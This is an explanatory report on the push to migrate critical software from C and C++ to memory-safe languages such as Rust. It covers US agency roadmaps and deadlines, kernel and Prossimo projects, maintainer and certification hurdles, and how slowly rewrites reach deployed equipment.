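The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign the roadmap, because they saw memory safety as a question of business strategy. They expected the change to take years and advised companies to begin with small new projects. For old code, they suggested replacing one self-contained component at a time and running the two versions side by side until their results consistently matched.

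The agencies also wrote that no effort could rewrite all the widely used C and C++ libraries "anytime soon". That was reasonable in 2023, when no AI agent could translate a program the size of Bun. Their other advice remains more relevant because it concerns training, dependencies and testing.

The White House (2024) followed in February with *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report that urged manufacturers to adopt memory-safe languages and researchers to find better ways to measure software security. Anjana Rajan, one of the officials responsible for the report, traced five notorious attacks and flaws to memory-safety bugs, from the Morris worm of 1988 to the Blastpass exploit of 2023. The administration wanted to shift some of the responsibility for security from individuals and small businesses to large technology companies and the government, but the report gave companies no new legal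 duties.

### How much critical code is memory-unsafe?

In June 2024, CISA, the FBI and their Australian and Canadian partners examined 172 important open-source projects for code in memory-unsafe languages. Their report, *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), found such code in 90 of them, or 52%. Memory-unsafe code made up 55% of all lines, about 174 million out of 315 million.

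The 52% figure is a poor measure of risk, because a project counts even if it has only a few lines of C. One project, `packaging`, has six lines of C, in a test file that users never run. The median project has 25 unsafe lines, but a quarter of the projects have more than 136,000 each and account for nearly all the migration work.

The 55% figure is probably too high. Three of the five largest projects are the Linux kernel or versions of it (`kvm` and `linux-yocto-contrib`), and each has around 25 million lines, almost all in C. Counting the kernel once would lower the unsafe share to roughly 47%, or about 125 million lines. That is still more than the 100 million lines Bradley and Sastry propose to translate.

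CISA also examined the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages. All three relied on components written in memory-unsafe languages, so a roadmap has to cover third-party libraries too.

### A deadline without a penalty

CISA and the FBI used their strongest wording in a list of bad practices first published in October 2024. The revised version, CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), calls it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language is readily available. It also calls it "dangerous" to sell an existing product written in a memory-unsafe language without a published memory-safety roadmap. The first version gave companies until 1 January 2026 to publish a roadmap, and the revision set the deadline at the end of 2025.

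A roadmap should significantly reduce memory-safety bugs, starting with the riskiest components, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. The two agencies accept compiler and hardware protections as short-term measures while a company moves to safer languages. They also say the document "imposes no requirement".

Products whose makers have announced that support will end before 2030 don't need a roadmap. This exemption makes sense for products that will soon go out of use, but industrial equipment often stays in use long after support ends. A controller whose support ends in 2029 might still be running in 2040, without a rewrite or new patches.

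CISA and the NSA published another voluntary guide in June 2025, about the difficulties of adopting memory-safe languages and ways to address them. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* encourages companies, universities and government bodies to read the guide and support adoption.

### What happened after the deadline?

CISA keeps no central list of roadmaps and doesn't check whether companies follow them, so the compliance rate is unknown. In 2024, before the deadline, Google explained its strategy of writing new code in memory-safe languages, but it didn't include the dated phases that the agencies asked for. The best-known target at Microsoft, removing all C and C++ by 2030, was one engineer's personal goal.

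Hundreds of companies signed CISA's separate Secure by Design pledge, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That number is a poor measure of progress on memory safety because each company promises to work on reducing at least one class of vulnerability of its choice, which could be injection flaws. Help Net Security observes that years of such pledges have underdelivered and that CISA's August 2026 review doesn't examine why.

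That review still urges companies to eliminate whole classes of flaw and publish roadmaps for those that remain, so the advice has continued under a new administration. But CISA has less capacity to promote it. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from major workforce cuts.

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the Secure by Design work at CISA before leaving the agency, launched a non-profit called the Software Safety Institute in November 2026. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that the software industry rewards speed over safety and leaves customers to bear the cost. They want to change market forces and policy as well as engineering practice. The weak response to the roadmaps supports their argument, because companies that ignored the deadline lost nothing.

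The US government gives its own agencies binding orders, but a recent one concerns patching. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that directive BOD 26-04 tells federal organisations to prioritise vulnerabilities by real-world risk. That helps them decide which flaws to fix first, but gives suppliers little reason to eliminate a whole class of flaws.

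The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which imposes 24-hour reporting and strict supply-chain duties on makers of software and hardware, as Daws (2026) explains in *How the EU Cyber Resilience Act governs supply chain security*. The reporting duties began in September 2026, and most of the others apply from December 2027. The Act doesn't prescribe a programming language, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent vulnerabilities, because they must handle any that arise during a product's support period.

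Britain may also make software companies liable for cyber breaches. The government will consult in 2027 on who should be liable, and it hasn't decided whether to create new duties for vendors. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the commitment is a single bullet point in the 166-page October budget. Liability could do more for memory safety than more guidance would, though a law is probably years away.

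### Rust in operating-system kernels

A kernel controls the rest of the computer, so a memory-safety bug there can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Linux's maintainers accepted Rust as an experiment in version 6.1, released in December 2022. Three years later, they agreed that the experiment had succeeded and that Rust would stay. At that point, Rust made up well under 1% of the kernel's code.

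Most of the Rust work in the Linux kernel so far has gone into new drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate hardware. The main example of a rewrite is Binder, which carries messages between Android programs. Apps can send it data directly, and attackers have repeatedly exploited the C version. Google's Rust version joined the C version in the official kernel with Linux 6.18, in November 2025.

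A few weeks later, Rust Binder became the first Rust code in Linux to receive a CVE. Two threads could change the same list at once inside an unsafe block, which corrupted the list's pointers and could crash the kernel. Linux developers published 159 CVEs for C code on the same day, but the kernel contains so little Rust that comparing the two counts overstates Rust's advantage.

Android phones already ran some Rust in their kernels by then. Android 16 devices with the 6.12 kernel have a Rust version of ashmem, which lets programs share memory. Microsoft has also moved a small part of the Windows graphics code to Rust. In 2025, the security firm Check Point found a way to crash Windows through that code. A Rust bounds check detected an invalid access, and the whole computer stopped because nothing above the kernel could restart the failed part. In C, the same mistake might have let an attacker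 corrupt memory.

### Prossimo and the internet's plumbing

The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, runs Prossimo (memorysafety.org), which pays developers to write memory-safe versions of software that the internet depends on. Gran (2024), in *White House, Craig Newmark Support Memory Safe Software*, notes that it was the only US charity mentioned in *Back to the Building Blocks*.

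Its projects include Rustls for encrypted connections, Hickory DNS for looking up internet names, ntpd-rs for setting clocks, and sudo-rs, a version of the command that gives Linux users administrator rights. It has also supported work on Rust in Linux. People wrote most of this code before the agents of 2026 and designed it for Rust.

Adoption was easiest at Let's Encrypt, which has close ties to the project behind ntpd-rs. It moved its own servers to ntpd-rs in 2024 without having to persuade anybody else to change. Sudo-rs took longer. It had its first stable release in August 2023 and became the default in Ubuntu 25.10 in October 2025. Ubuntu's long-term release, which cautious organisations prefer, followed in April 2026.

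Rav1d, Prossimo's Rust port of the video decoder dav1d, was about 5% slower than the original, and in 2025 Prossimo offered $20,000 to anyone who could eliminate the difference. A streaming company that decodes billions of frames may care more about a 5% slowdown than about a vulnerability nobody has found. Rav1d also keeps dav1d's hand-written assembly code, which the Rust compiler cannot check.

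### Maintainers and reviewers

Curl's experience shows that money and a willing maintainer may not be enough to get Rust code into wide use. In 2020, the Internet Security Research Group began paying for curl to use Hyper, a Rust library, to handle web requests. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, accepted the idea and did much of the work. The new code eventually passed nearly all of curl's tests, but hardly anyone used it, and few developers knew both C and Rust well enough to finish it. Curl dropped Hyper in early 2025. An AI agent could probably have fixed the last failing tests, but that wouldn't have solved the lack of users.

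Other maintainers oppose any use of Rust with their code. In early 2025, Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the part of Linux that lets devices access memory directly, rejected a Rust wrapper for it, even though the Rust developers had offered to maintain the wrapper themselves. He objected that a second language would make the whole kernel harder to maintain. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, answered that maintainers could ignore Rust but couldn't stop others from using their interfaces in Rust code, and the wrapper was merged.

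Hellwig's worry was reasonable, because when somebody changes a C interface, somebody else must repair the Rust that depends on it, and that person needs to understand both languages and the hardware. Vumetric's *CISA Report Finds Most Open-Source Projects Contain Memory-Unsafe Code* (2024) quotes a similar warning that maintainers may lack the resources and expertise for a rewrite.

Reviewing translations of the 125 million unsafe lines in CISA's sample would take roughly 570 person-years, even if the Rust were no longer than the C. This assumes that one person can carefully read 1,000 lines a day, which is optimistic, and works 220 days a year. Few people can do this work, and most of them are already employed. AI reviewers would reduce the load, but a maintainer who can't read Rust would still have to decide whether to trust their reviews.

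### Fitting into old programs

Linux distributions install one copy of a common library and let thousands of programs share it. Replacing that copy would protect all of them at once, but only if the new library is binary-compatible, meaning that programs compiled for the old one still work without recompiling.

This goes beyond having functions with the same names. Take a small C structure:

```c
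struct item { char kind; int size; char flag; };
```

On most computers, a C compiler puts `size` four bytes from the start and makes the structure 12 bytes long. The Rust compiler may reorder the fields. It usually puts `size` first, which shrinks the structure to eight bytes. A program already compiled for the C library would still read `size` from byte four and get the wrong data.

The Rust programmer can prevent this by adding `#[repr(C)]`, which makes the compiler use C's layout. A constraint that is harder to remove arises when the calling program allocates the structure itself. The new library then can't add a field to record, say, the length of a buffer, so it has to rely on the length the caller gives it.

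The alternative is to recompile every program with an ordinary Rust interface, which gives the compiler more to check. But Rust doesn't guarantee the same memory layout from one compiler version to the next, so developers usually copy Rust libraries into each program instead of sharing them. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, the distribution must rebuild and send out every program that contains it.

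### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

In safety-critical industries, a manufacturer has to show an assessor or regulator that its software is fit for use. The main standards are ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 62304 for medical devices and IEC 61508 for industrial control, including some equipment in power plants. None of them bans Rust, but much of the evidence they require is specific to one version of the code.

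For the most critical aircraft software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Consider a rule that lets the brakes engage only when:

```c
on_ground && speed < 80
```

Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one where only `on_ground` is false, and one where only the speed condition is false. A program with tens of thousands of such decisions needs many tests, and the developers must repeat them on the new code.

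Rust's compiler inserts bounds checks that don't appear in the source code. At its highest level, DO-178C requires extra verification of machine code that developers cannot trace directly to the source, so they have to account for these checks. They must also measure the worst-case running time again, because a late output from a control program can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

On the other hand, certified software is better prepared for translation than most neglected libraries, because its owner already has written requirements and tests based on them, and both can be reused in the new language. The AI system that writes the code does not need its own certificate if the developers fully verify its output. The translation could therefore be cheap, but verification could still cost nearly as much as before.

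The German assessor TÜV SÜD approved the Rust compiler Ferrocene for car and industrial software in 2023, and Volvo used Rust for one small processor in its EX90, on sale since 2024. Both steps help new Rust code more than translated code. Aircraft makers may prefer Ada or its stricter subset, SPARK, because they have decades of experience with them. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026) reports that more than 500 decision-makers in embedded software ranked Ada, SPARK and Rust highest for safety and security. The article is an advertisement, so its ranking deserves some caution. Still, a translator that produces only Rust may not suit every owner of critical code.

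The US medical device regulator, the FDA, generally doesn't ask for a new application when a change to a device only strengthens security. Rewriting the device's whole program in another language could affect how it works, so that may well need a new application. A manufacturer would have to decide whether fixing a bug that might never harm a patient justifies months of testing and review.

### Equipment that nobody updates

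Once a rewrite is approved, the equipment's owner still has to install it. Many industrial controllers have no automatic updates, and updating them means stopping a production line or part of a power station. Some owners do this once a year, and others never do. CISA adds that availability is the priority in these systems, and that they often lack the tools developers have on ordinary computers.

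Even where patches are available, many owners install them slowly. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Attackers were already using these flaws, so owners had a strong reason to act quickly. They have no such reason to install a rewrite, but it may still spread faster than this in products that update themselves, because users don't have to decide separately to install it.

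### How long does a rewrite take to arrive?

Nobody seems to have measured the delay across many projects, but a few cases give a rough idea. The times below are counted from when a working version existed.

| Route | Example | Time to general use |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates its own product | Bun | 1 month in Claude Code, 3 months for everyone |
| Linux distribution | sudo-rs | 26 months to Ubuntu's default, 32 to its long-term release |
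| Linux kernel | Binder | 2 years to the official kernel, longer to most phones |
| New cars only | none yet | about 15 years to half of all cars |

The last row is an estimate. The average car on American roads is nearly 13 years old, so software that arrives only in new cars would take about that long to reach half the cars on the road. Certification might add two years. Cars that download updates could get the software much sooner. A factory controller with a working life of 25 years could take just as long as a car that doesn't download updates.

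The two Linux cases probably overstate the delay for a well-tested AI translation, because sudo-rs lacked some features at its first stable release and Google kept improving Binder while waiting for other parts of Linux to support it. But the cases understate the time to reach users, many of whom stay on an old release for years.

There is no reliable estimate of how likely somebody is to steal a capable model first, so the next table uses two invented rates. If the chance of a theft is *h* each year, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

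| Time until the rewrite is in use | 10% chance of theft a year | 30% chance of theft a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 9% |
| 2½ years | 23% | 59% |
| 15 years | 79% | over 99% |

A rewrite that takes three months to deploy will probably be in place before a theft at either rate, but one that takes 15 years almost certainly won't be at the higher rate. The table leaves out the months or years needed to write and check the code. It also covers only theft, although attackers can already download a capable model such as GLM-5.3.

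Delays are shortest for products whose developers control both the code and the updates, such as browsers and cloud services. Phones come next, at least while their makers support them. Attackers depend on memory-safety bugs most when they target browsers and phones, so starting the migration there would bring the largest benefit soonest. An owner can better protect a controller that will run unchanged until 2040 by keeping it off the internet.
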